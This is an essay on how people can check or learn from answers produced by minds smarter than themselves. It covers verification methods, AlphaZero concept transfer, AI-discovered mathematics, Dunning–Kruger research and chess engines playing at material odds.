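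The gap between the work of finding a number's prime factors and the work of checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. Finding the two 300-digit prime factors of a 600-digit number by dividing by each prime in turn could take about 10^297 attempts. Checking them by long multiplication takes 90,000 single-digit multiplications, which a patient person could finish in a few weeks. Mathematicians know much faster ways to factor than trying every prime, but nobody has publicly factored a well-chosen number of this size.

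In computer science, NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that is easy to check. The P versus NP question, which is still open, is whether all of these problems can also be solved efficiently. Most experts suspect the answer is no, which would mean that for many of these problems, finding a solution is harder than checking one.

Proving that no better solution exists can be harder than checking a given solution. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes how Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003. Anyone with the data could confirm that the route visited every place and was 855,597 units long. Proving that it was the shortest route took another fourteen months, and the whole computation used the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on a single computer. If a superintelligence gave us the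 best possible plan, we might likewise be able to confirm that it was good, but not that it was the best.

### Asking questions at random

A weak checker can sometimes get around this by questioning the stronger mind. Computer scientists call such an exchange an interactive proof, and a simple example involves two balls and a color-blind person.

A friend tells a color-blind person that one of two balls is red and the other green. The balls look identical to the color-blind person, who holds them behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. The friend will always answer correctly if the balls differ in color, but otherwise can only guess and will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is less than one in a million, so twenty correct answers give the color-blind person excellent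 evidence of a difference they cannot see.

The method works even if the friend is dishonest, because the checker's questions are random and the friend can't prepare for them. In 1990 the computer scientist Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that a modest computer can use such questions to check the answer to any problem that is solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an astronomically long time.

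Sometimes a single message from a powerful but untrusted helper is enough to let a weaker checker verify an answer. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A "yes" is easy to check, because the helper can point to the three numbers. For a "no", the textbook method in effect goes through every pair of numbers and looks for a third that cancels them, and a list of a million numbers contains about half a trillion pairs. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, mention a protocol in which the helper sends a proof and the checker tests it with random choices. The checker's work then grows only slightly faster than the length of the list.

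Proof assistants, such as Lean, are programs that check every step of a mathematical proof against the rules of logic. This takes no insight into the proof, and a person relying on the program needs only to make sure that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Such checking matters more now that AI produces proofs in bulk. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models and soon withdrew three. All three came from a group without Lean proofs.

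### Questions without a good check

All of these methods require a question with an exact meaning, and many important questions don't have one. No procedure can confirm that advice is wise or that a research problem is worth years of work. Other questions, such as whether a new drug causes harm after forty years, are exact enough, but we have to wait for the answer. Programs are hard to check for another reason. A program that passes every test may still fail on an untested input, and Rice's theorem means that no method can catch every such fault in every program.

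We can often check a plan by trying it, as with the air conditioner. This works well when a trial takes little time or money and we can undo the damage if it fails, but we couldn't fully test a plan to alter the climate or reorganize an economy without carrying it out. We would have to judge such a plan from the explanation that came with it, and a more intelligent mind may know better than we do what will persuade us. A convincing explanation is therefore much weaker evidence that a plan will work than a multiplication that comes out right is for the answer it checks.

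### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Even a perfect check can show only that an answer is right. Whether people can also learn why it is right is partly an empirical question, and chess is a good place to study it because machines have played far better than people for many years.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract new ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games. Its neural network turns each position into thousands of internal numbers. The researchers chose difficult positions, where two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training chose different moves. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had examined and rejected, and calculated which pattern in the internal numbers distinguished the chosen line from the rejected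 ones. They treated each such pattern as a concept.

The researchers filtered these patterns in two steps. First they tried to teach each pattern to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet have it, and kept the pattern only if that version got better at new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6 percent of the patterns. They then removed about a quarter of the rest because these did not distinguish AlphaZero's games clearly enough from human ones.

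Four of the world's best players took part in the final test: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each attempted a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted a new set based on the same concepts. Three players had 12 puzzles in each set, and their scores rose from 0 to 5, from 4 to 7 and from 3 to 5. The fourth had 16 and went from 6 to 7. Altogether they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 52 afterward.

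Some of the ideas went against ordinary chess teaching. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke a small pawn move. This created a weakness that would later allow it to give up its queen for a bishop and a knight, which players normally regard as a terrible exchange. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move, but called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing the solution. This player solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. The teaching did not work for another concept, which involved giving up material to take control of space. A player found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but missed it in a later one.

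The results are encouraging, but the sample was only four players. Nearly half of the total gain came from the player who started at zero. The other three together went from 13 to 19 correct out of 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second set of puzzles may have been easier than the first, and there was no comparison group of grandmasters who solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The scoring was also oddly strict, because an answer was correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. Players sometimes mentioned that move in their notes but chose another, and were marked wrong. The journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes the human study as preliminary and the result as a proof of concept.

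The study gives some evidence that top players can learn some of what a superhuman program knows, but it doesn't show whether they could learn most of it. The test used only the few concepts that had passed a filter for teachability, and the pupils were among the best players in the world. Part of AlphaZero's strength also comes from calculating far more than any person can, which people can't be taught to do.

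### Explaining an answer after the fact

Mathematics provided a different kind of test in 2026, when AI began to produce important results that nobody had understood in advance. One striking result concerned the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 and is about polynomial maps. Such a map takes a short list of numbers and produces a new list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture held that if you can undo a polynomial map near every point, you can undo it as a whole.

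In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Fable found a map of three variables for which the Jacobian conjecture is false. The counterexample is easy to check. The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output alone isn't enough to tell which input it came from. A slightly longer calculation shows that the map is reversible near every point. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with another proof assistant, Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

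It was much less clear why such a map should exist. For the longer calculation to work, 1,329 coefficients must all be zero, but the three polynomials that make up the map have at most 360 coefficients to adjust. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that the example looked like "a massive miracle". His post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), published the day after the announcement, builds on explanations that others had already found and removes most of the mystery.

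Tao's version starts with multiplying simple polynomials. For example, x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 equals (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). You can write it as a linear factor times a quadratic one in three ways, depending on which factor you leave on its own. Someone who knows only the product can't tell which of the three pairs you started with. But a pair very close to yours has a linear factor with nearly the same root, so it can't be one of the other two, and its product must differ from yours. Multiplication is therefore a map that you can undo locally but not globally, provided the linear and quadratic factors never share a root.

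The last step was to show that the pairs could form a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, as the conjecture requires. This works only if one restricts the products in a particular way. Tao confirmed this by calculation but admitted that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation, so even a very good mathematician's understanding of the example still has a small gap. He also said that he had discussed the problem with an AI chatbot and used it to confirm some of the calculations.

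According to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg said that the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing", except that there are a great many polynomials and that machines can check more of them than people can. The formula alone does explain very little. But Tao thought it highly unlikely that anyone could have found the map by brute force, and his account shows an idea behind it, whether or not Fable used that idea to find it.

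### Simplifying an AI's algorithm

People had an easier time with 3SUM. For decades, computer scientists believed that no algorithm could substantially beat the textbook methods for 3SUM or for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. For an input of size n, these methods take time proportional to n² and n³. Claude found an algorithm that lowers both exponents, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then worked to understand, simplify and strengthen it. Their versions take time proportional to n^1.9992 and n^2.9995. The result matters because it shows that a limit many people had relied on does not exist. For a million numbers, the lower 3SUM exponent would save only about 1 percent of the running time, and the algorithm has so much other overhead that it is useless in practice.

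The published algorithm is a variation on familiar methods. Earlier researchers had shown that both problems can be reduced to multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers and reading off a small selection of the results. The usual fast methods compute every result, but the new algorithm takes a method from 1982 and leaves out the steps that serve only the unwanted ones. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried nearly the same approach with different formulas and failed. They lacked only one part of the solution, which helps explain why they could follow it once they had it.

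During the project, they and Claude also produced algorithms with slightly better exponents, but they left these out of the paper because the algorithms were much more complicated. If AI keeps improving on its own results, choices like this will probably become more common, and the version people understand may not be the best one available.

### When authors don't understand their own papers

Some researchers regret it when AI, rather than a person, finds the answer, even if the answer is correct. Russell Impagliazzo helped propose a well-known hypothesis about the limits of computation. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said their models had disproved it. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Impagliazzo said he would have much preferred the discovery to come from a human who could explain the thought process behind it, because that process is often more valuable than the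 solution. He expected AI to take over most of the solving while people verify and explain the results, "until next year, when AI progresses further".

Even if people can understand anything that someone can explain to them, as some philosophers hold, understanding takes time, and AI can now produce results faster than experts can absorb them. This has become a problem for STOC, a leading annual conference in theoretical computer science. It received about 800 submissions in each of the past two years, and its organizers thought it would likely receive 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* states that AI tools make it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems "without the need for the authors to understand the problem". The organizers feared that some speakers would be unable to answer basic questions about their own work.

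STOC's *Call for Papers* allows authors to use AI as long as they disclose any substantial use, but every listed author must be human and take responsibility for the paper. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and all submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Each submission also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the main ideas and why they matter. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

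A correct proof of an important theorem could therefore be rejected because its authors can't explain it. That rule is reasonable for a conference, which exists partly so that people can learn from one another, but it would be a strange way to decide what is true. The video is also an imperfect test of understanding, because an author could rehearse an explanation written by AI, and reviewers can't ask questions until the authors speak in Atlanta in June 2027.

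## Why do estimates made from one's own intelligence go wrong?

No superintelligence exists yet, so nobody can check its answers or study its games. People usually estimate what one could do by imagining what they would do in its place. Estimates made this way can be much too low or much too high.

### The best plan you can think of

Suppose a problem has eight possible solutions, worth 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80 points, and you can think of three of them, worth 20, 40 and 50. You would choose the one worth 50. A mind that can think of everything you can will score at least 50, and if it thinks of all eight solutions it will score 80. Your best score is a lower bound on what the better mind could achieve, but you can't tell how much higher that mind could score.

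This holds only if you judge your ideas correctly. If you think the 20-point solution is worth 100, your estimate is higher than any mind could score. Even small errors with no overall bias can make your estimate too high. Suppose you think of four solutions that are each worth 50, and you misjudge each by 20 points, with equal chances of going too high or too low. You will pick the one that looks best, and it will look worth 70 unless all four errors are downward, which happens one time in 16. Your estimate will average 67.5, and with more ideas it would be even closer to 70. People with many ideas and unreliable judgment will therefore tend to overestimate.

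How much is gained by considering more plans depends on the problem. Suppose you can think of ten plans and a superintelligence can think of a thousand. If the values of plans are spread evenly between 0 and 100, your best plan will typically be worth about 93 and the superintelligence's about 99.9. If instead half of all plans are worth more than 2, a tenth more than 10, a hundredth more than 100, and so on without limit, your best will typically be worth about 15 and the superintelligence's more than 1,400. Your ten plans are weak evidence about which kind of problem you have, because the two kinds differ mostly in the plans you didn't think of. People who expect a superintelligence to have vast powers and people who expect diminishing returns often disagree about which kind of problem it would face.

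Yudkowsky uses the lower-bound argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone. He describes one way it might overpower humanity and calls this his "lower-bound model", since a more intelligent mind could presumably find a better way. His plan sets a lower bound only if every step is possible, though a superintelligence might still find another route if one isn't.

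According to Yudkowsky, critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could figure out protein folding without planet-sized computers. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 then predicted protein shapes without such computers. The critics had assumed that a problem that was hard for them would be hard for any mind. Their mistake doesn't show that the other steps in Yudkowsky's plan are possible.

A person's own abilities should set a lower bound on their estimate of what a superintelligence could do, but some people guess lower. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that sees the world only through a webcam. He expected readers to ask how it could know how to interpret a flat picture. They assume it doesn't know because nobody has told it. Yet many of those readers, if given a large grid of unexplained numbers, would soon notice that neighboring numbers tend to be similar,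 and some would guess that the grid was an image. Yudkowsky complains that people don't credit the machine with even their own creativity. To get around this, he had written a story about a civilization with thousands of Einsteins who think for decades.

### Solutions people don't know they missed

The lower bound would be more useful if people knew roughly how many solutions they had missed, but experiments suggest that they don't. In *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (2011), the psychologist David Dunning describes several such experiments that he ran with Deanna Caputo. In one, people had three minutes for each of three puzzles in Boggle, a game in which players look for words in a four-by-four grid of letters. On average they thought they had missed 18 words, but they had missed 154.

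Some of the Boggle puzzles contained far more words than others, but players' guesses about how many they had missed were unrelated to the true number. They rated their own ability only by the words they had found, and lowered their ratings when the experimenters showed them the full list. In a follow-up, players who learned what they had missed also bet less money that they could beat another student. Many Boggle words are obscure, such as "nim" and "fie", so players may never have heard of some they missed. This makes the game a better model of the problem, because a more intelligent mind may also use ideas we have never heard of.

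Training helps only with the kinds of error it covers. Dunning cites a study in which first-year nursing students dressed a wound, then watched a video of their work with an instructor. Of the contamination the instructor identified, they spotted 92 percent of the cases caused by misusing gloves, but only 15 percent of those involving swabs. In another study, 95 medical students performed a resuscitation exercise. Three thought they had failed, but the examiner failed 36.

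Boggle players revised their opinions when they saw the full list of answers. According to *You can't be blamed for the unknown unknowns* (Jarrett, 2005), Caputo and Dunning pointed out that nobody could print such a list for designing an important building or writing a classic country song. The same is true of any rich domain, so someone who estimates what a superintelligence could do in business or science will never see such a list.

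### Recognizing better work

People might still correct their estimates by watching minds better than their own, if they can recognize better work. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Kruger and Dunning tested this by giving 84 Cornell students a 20-question grammar test. The weakest quarter scored at the 10th percentile on average, but thought they had scored at the 61st.

A few weeks later, the researchers invited the strongest and weakest quarters of the students back and asked each student to grade five classmates' tests. The strong students' grades had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the weak students (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). Everyone then looked at their own test again and re-estimated their rank. The strong students raised their estimates because they had seen that others did worse than they had assumed. The weak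 students didn't lower their estimates, even though they had seen better work than their own.

In another of the experiments, students attempted logic puzzles, and the weakest quarter got an average of 0.3 out of 10 right. Some of them then spent about ten minutes learning how to solve such puzzles, and their average estimate of their own score fell from 5.3 to 1.0. Those who did an unrelated task instead raised their estimate from 5.8 to 6.3. Students could see their mistakes once they knew enough to avoid them. This remedy is mostly unavailable for judging a superintelligence, because no course can bring people up to its level, although the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves may have come slightly closer to AlphaZero's level.

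The exceptions are activities where anyone can see the result. Kruger and Dunning noted that few people would bet on themselves against Tiger Woods. In Nautilus' *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026), Dunning says he knows he is a horrible golfer because he can see his ball land in the poison ivy.

### Is the Dunning–Kruger effect real?

Across their experiments, Kruger and Dunning found that the weakest quarter of participants scored at the 12th percentile but guessed they were at the 62nd. This became famous as the Dunning–Kruger effect, the idea that the least able people overestimate themselves most because they lack the skill to see their errors. Critics think most of the effect is a statistical illusion.

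The argument is easiest to see in an extreme case. Suppose no student had any idea how well they had done, and all of them guessed the 65th percentile because most people think they are a bit above average. The bottom quarter, who on average are at about the 12th percentile, would overestimate themselves by more than 50 percentile points. The top quarter would underestimate themselves by more than 20. This pattern looks much like the published results, though in this case the weak students are no worse at judging themselves than the strong ones.

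Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, tried to distinguish the two explanations by asking 929 people to rate their own intelligence and giving them a difficult test of visual puzzles. If the least able were especially bad at judging themselves, their ratings should have been more scattered than other people's, or the relation between ratings and scores should have bent at the low end. They found neither. Gignac (2024), in *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, analyzed two samples of about 3,500 people who had taken grammar and logic tests. The effect was at most 7 to 9 percentile points, and it appeared only in about 0.2 percent of participants, all of whom scored no better than chance.

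Defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect have replied to the critics. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objected to how the 2020 study converted people's self-ratings into IQ points. Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, combined 18 tests taken between the ages of 5 and 16 and found that the effect did exist. Dunning told Nautilus that the standard corrections for the statistical problem reduce the effect only a little. The critics' explanation also doesn't account for the logic course, which changed the weak students' estimates without changing their original scores, though only 19 of the weakest students took it.

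Researchers still dispute the size of the effect, but this matters less here than one might expect. Critics deny that weak performers are especially bad at judging their own level, but their explanation depends on nearly everyone's self-assessment being inaccurate. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2024), a meta-analysis, notes that earlier reviews had found only a moderate correlation between people's ratings of their own intelligence and their test scores. The dispute doesn't affect the Boggle result, which concerns what players in general failed to notice.

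### Judging other minds

People are somewhat better at ranking others. *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a German study in which 198 people watched 50 one-minute videos of strangers doing things like reading a weather report aloud or explaining the word "symmetry", and rated the strangers' intelligence. More intelligent viewers were more accurate. The good judges relied on how clearly the strangers spoke, their vocabulary, and what they said. Most of the viewers were students, many of them in psychology, so the general public might do worse.

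In *How experts and novices judge other people’s knowledgeability from language use* (2024), participants read two people's descriptions of an image and guessed which writer had scored higher on a general-knowledge quiz. They were right 65 percent of the time with one description from each writer and 74 percent with twelve. Because the quiz was short and imperfect, even someone who knew the writers' results on half of it could have predicted who scored higher on the other half only 79 percent of the time.

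In both studies, the judges and the people they judged were within the human range. It is less clear that a short conversation can reveal an ability far above that range. The economist Noah Smith has remarked that AI became much better at mathematics, coding and forecasting over a year, but the ordinary chatbot didn't seem much more intelligent. Smith suggested on the blog Noahpinion in 2026 that people may already be close to the theoretical maximum in some kinds of thinking, such as choosing a restaurant or recommending a film.

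The grading experiments suggest another explanation, that we can't tell good conversation from better. Chatbots would seem the same to us under either explanation. One could test this by checking whether people enjoy the films the newer model recommends more than those the older one recommends. If they do, the advice has improved, whether or not it sounds more intelligent.

### How estimates err upward

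People overlook obstacles as well as solutions. Suppose a plan has to get past ten obstacles, with a 90 percent chance of getting past each. If you notice only three of them, you will put the plan's chance of success at 73 percent, when it is actually 35 percent. Not seeing an obstacle is good evidence that there is none only if you would probably have seen one. We are less likely to notice obstacles in fields we know little about, so plans in those fields can look the easiest.

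Dunning gives the example of parents who prepare their home for a baby. They put gates on the stairs and wonder about the electrical outlets, but it may never occur to them that a baby could get caught in a blind cord or eat a poisonous houseplant. We miss other obstacles because we don't face them ourselves. In a talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026), Dunning listed small troubles, including ill-fitting scissors, spiral notebooks and ink on the hand, and asked what they had in common. The answer was left-handedness, which is easier to guess for the about 11 percent of people who are left-handed, because they live with these troubles.

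A superintelligence would notice more of the obstacles to a plan than we do, and could get around many of them. But if an obstacle is a law of nature, the superintelligence would only find out sooner that the plan fails.

A vague understanding of how something works also makes plans look better than they are. Dunning cites research in which people claimed to know how helicopters, flush toilets and cylinder locks work, then backed down when they tried to explain them. Someone who says that a superintelligence would "just invent" a cure or a new kind of engine has usually not tried to explain the steps. The superintelligence might well know them, but the speaker has little basis for being confident that they exist.

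People will form opinions from very little. In one survey, 11 percent of people gave an opinion on an "agricultural trade act" that did not exist, even though they could have said they didn't know. Without that option, about 36 percent gave one. They drew on whatever seemed relevant, such as their views on imports from Japan, which Dunning calls "reach-around knowledge". Nobody has met a superintelligence, so we all have to draw on something else, and for many people the most vivid material comes from fiction.

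In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky says he learned at twelve about the Jupiter Brain, an imagined computer the size of a planet, and that such things came to fill the far end of his scale of intelligence. He admits that this is the fallacy of generalizing from fictional evidence. He still thinks science fiction helps, because people who have never imagined a world without humans at the top may be unable to take one seriously. Fiction can suggest possibilities, but it provides no evidence that any of them would work, because the author of a story decides whether the plan succeeds.

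Yudkowsky warns that if you imagine what a superintelligence would say, "it is only your own mind talking", whether you imagine a godlike machine or a modest one. In the same essay, he calculates that a month of 16-hour days has time for 5,760 important insights, since each takes no more than five minutes to experience. He adds that humans can't work this efficiently. But the number may be a poor guide for other minds too, because an idea that arrives in five minutes may depend on months of preparation or on an experiment that somebody has to run first.

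Smith suggests in a footnote that vanity also plays a part. He thinks many intelligent people tacitly assume that the quality that made them stand out among their peers is "the font of all value". Smith offers no data, but Kruger and Dunning mention an older finding that fits his suggestion, that people tend to define vague abilities in ways that favor their own strengths. Even if Smith is right about the motive, the belief could still be true. Vanity could also have the opposite effect, since an expert may not want to believe that a machine could do the same work better.

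Smith also thinks that focusing on what clever people do well can make us underestimate AI. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimeter high. No single employee knows how to make them, because the skill consists of many small tricks spread across the workforce. An AI that recorded everything such workers did might learn many of them without being a genius. Someone who pictures a superintelligence as a brilliant physicist could easily overlook this possibility.

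Expertise doesn't remove the problem. Dunning told Nautilus that experts are better than novices at telling when they are right, but even more confident when they are wrong. They may also give opinions outside their own field, as many did about vaccines during the pandemic.

### Methods that depend less on the estimator

Some simple habits reduce these errors. In a "pre-mortem", the members of a group imagine that their plan has failed badly and explain what went wrong. Other people may also point out options and obstacles that you missed, if they aren't afraid to speak up. But these habits can't uncover options that no human could think of.

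Engineers deal with unknown dangers by adding a safety margin. According to Dunning, architects calculate how much concrete a building needs and then use eight times as much. This works because builders have long experience of how buildings fail. Nobody knows how much to adjust an estimate of what a superintelligence could do, or even whether to raise or lower it.

A better approach is to start from limits that apply to every mind. The answer to a yes-or-no question can at best halve the remaining possibilities on average. Twenty answers can single out one possibility from about a million, and no mind, however intelligent, can do better in general. Physics sets similar bounds on speed and energy. These bounds are reliable, but they are often so far above what people can do that they leave most of the question unanswered. Yudkowsky accepts that there are limits on how much a mind can learn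 from evidence, but thinks they "seem very high".

We can learn about the range in between from measured trends. For example, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab forecast when AI will match the top human performers without anyone having to imagine how an AI would solve a problem. But trends can change, and a trend in test scores doesn't show what a mind with a much higher score could do outside the test.

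When a mind already exists, we can often predict the outcome of its actions without predicting the actions themselves, as in Vingean uncertainty. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical match in which all the world's chess grandmasters work together against AlphaZero, with a day for each move. Nobody has held this match, but the post's author would bet their life savings on AlphaZero. For a new kind of task, we would rarely have such good evidence of which side is stronger.

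Track records can turn such predictions into numbers. Chess players have Elo ratings that rise or fall with each result, and every 400 points of difference multiplies the stronger player's expected odds by ten. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, put the chance of beating the chess program Stockfish at one in 1.3 million, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,450 points. Nobody has played enough games to check this directly. The figure comes from a long chain of results between players of intermediate strength, and titotal thought the true chance was probably much lower. A rating also applies only to the game that produced it, so it doesn't show how Stockfish would do if it started without its queen. People who guess at this from their own sense of the game have often been wrong.

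## How large a handicap can superior play overcome in chess?

Chess players can make an unequal game fair by giving odds, where the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Removing pieces until both sides score equally shows how much material the difference in skill is worth. By the usual count, a pawn is worth one point, a knight or bishop three, a rook five and a queen nine, so each player starts with 39 points besides the king. Chess engines are so much better than people that they can give away a large part of this material. Before anyone had trained an engine to play at odds, writers on AI estimated how much it could give away, so we can check their estimates.

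### What an Elo rating predicts

An Elo rating predicts a player's average score against a given opponent, where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating)/400))

A chess master has a rating of about 2200 and a typical grandmaster about 2500. The blogger titotal's one-in-1.3-million chance against Stockfish comes from their ratings, about 1100 for titotal and 3549 for Stockfish. The difference is 2,449 points. Dividing that by 400 gives 6.12, and 10^6.12 is about 1.3 million.

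The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate a rating from a score. A player who scores 75 percent against opponents rated 2000 has performed like someone rated about 2190, which is called the player's performance rating. An engine that starts without its queen can also have a performance rating, which is the rating a person would need to score evenly against it.

### Two early tests of intuition

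The Effective Altruism Forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* made an estimate for AlphaZero, the program whose ideas the four grandmasters studied. It put AlphaZero's rating at 3500 and used an estimate by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman that a pawn is worth about 200 points. Without its queen, AlphaZero would then play at about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 "should reliably crush" it. (This treats the queen as ten pawns. With the usual nine, the answer would be 1700.)

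In 2023 titotal played ten games against Stockfish, which started without its queen, and won nine, losing the other after carelessly giving away the extra queen. The strategy was to avoid big mistakes and exchange pieces at every opportunity, because equal exchanges increase the relative advantage. At the start titotal had 39 points of material against 30, an advantage of 30 percent. Once all the bishops and knights were gone, it would be 27 against 18, or 50 percent, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces left to set traps with.

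Smaller handicaps were much harder to exploit. When Stockfish started without its two bishops, each side won two games. When it started without a rook, titotal lost about 20 games in a row before drawing one, and needed about 30 more to win. A rook starts in the corner and often does little until late in the game, so at first titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms. By the time the extra rook came into play, titotal had usually lost most of the advantage.

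Stockfish therefore scored only one out of ten without its queen. Against a player rated 1100, that is a performance rating of about 700, far below the 1500 that the forum post had predicted for AlphaZero. Ten games are a small sample, and titotal's rating was a rough conversion from online ratings, but even the forum post seems to have overestimated how much skill can make up for a missing queen.

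The value of a handicap also depends on the skill of the player who receives it. In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player of international master strength (around 2400), about 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Weaker players lose pieces by accident so often that an extra one hardly matters. As a child, titotal often lost to their father even with an extra queen.

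### Why Stockfish was the wrong opponent

Critics objected that Stockfish's developers had built it for ordinary chess, in which a strong player never loses a queen for nothing in the first few moves. They also pointed out that Stockfish chooses its moves as if the opponent will find the best reply. This is sensible against another engine but a poor way to play from a losing position against a person.

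Suppose an engine is losing and has two possible moves. A quiet move gives it a 5 percent chance of saving the game. The other move sets a trap that three players in ten would fall into, but loses at once against the rest. Against a typical person, the trap is six times as likely to work as the quiet move, yet an engine that assumes a perfect opponent will always choose the quiet move. Human grandmasters who give odds instead complicate the position and wait for a mistake. Some of the critics therefore predicted that an engine trained to exploit human errors would do far better than Stockfish had, and within two years one did.

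### Engines trained to give odds

The new engines are versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Its developers began with a setting called Contempt, which makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker than itself. This helped, but the engine still played badly when several pieces were missing. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) describes a network that evaluated positions as if its missing bishops were still on the board, so it neglected the weak squares they would have guarded.

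The developers then trained special networks. Kaufman, who runs the engines on his home computers, reports in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each network learned from 100,000 to 500,000 games. In these games, one side played a piece down against a program that imitated human play. The sides never switched roles, so the network learned to play well for one side and to expect human mistakes from the other.

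*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports an unofficial online match between the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman and a network fine-tuned for these games, which started without one of its knights. The network won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. The best earlier result at the same handicap and speed was by another engine, Komodo Dragon, which won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in matches with grandmasters.

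A second improvement was to the search, the part of the program that looks ahead. As an ordinary search continues, it concentrates more and more on the opponent's best replies. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, found that this eventually made Leela worse at playing without its queen. Against a fixed opponent, Leela won 23 percent of games when it examined 100 positions per move, 35 percent at 800, and only 25 percent at 20,000. The longer search found the right reply to each trap Leela could set, so Leela stopped setting them.

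Joshi's method stops updating its estimate of the opponent's likely replies after a small number of tries. If the search has by then tried one reply seven times and another three times, it keeps giving the first a 70 percent chance, even if the second turns out to refute the plan. The search for the engine's own moves continues as usual. With this change, Leela won 37, 58 and 82 percent of games at the same three settings and gained about 150 rating points against people online.

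An engine that relies too much on its opponent to blunder will sometimes blunder itself. In the discussion under Kaufman's post, the developer Kolby Mcgowan explained that newer versions therefore use part of their computation for an ordinary search.

### How people have done against them

By December 2025 the Leela odds engines had played more than a million games. These are some of the most informative results:

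| Leela's handicap | Pace | Opponent | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Blitz | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | Slow | 17 players in Jerusalem | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Queen for a knight | Blitz | Jeffery Xiong | Lost 14–20 |
| Queen | Bullet | Hikaru Nakamura | Drew the match |

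Each player has about a minute for the whole game in bullet chess, and about three minutes plus a second or two per move in these blitz games. Kaufman (2025) writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, had expected the missing rook to make more of a difference.

The strictest test, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, took place at a Jerusalem chess club on 29 November 2025. The human players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds per move, and could win prize money. Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer, with up to 12 games running at once. Starting each game without a rook, it scored 22 points out of 31 against opponents with an average rating of 2166, a performance rating of 2321. Many of the players were teenagers whose ratings probably lagged behind their strength, so 2321 may understate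 Leela's performance.

The five people who won simplified the game into endings where the extra rook was decisive. They had to play almost perfectly. The website that hosted the games scores each player's accuracy using Stockfish's analysis, and nobody won with less than 97 percent. Some players lost with 90 to 92 percent.

Without its queen, Leela can score about evenly in blitz against players close to international master level. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Kaufman, 2025) summarises a survey of games from March and April 2025, in which a person needed an online blitz rating of 2767 to break even when Leela moved first and 2607 when it moved second. These online ratings run a few hundred points higher than official ones.

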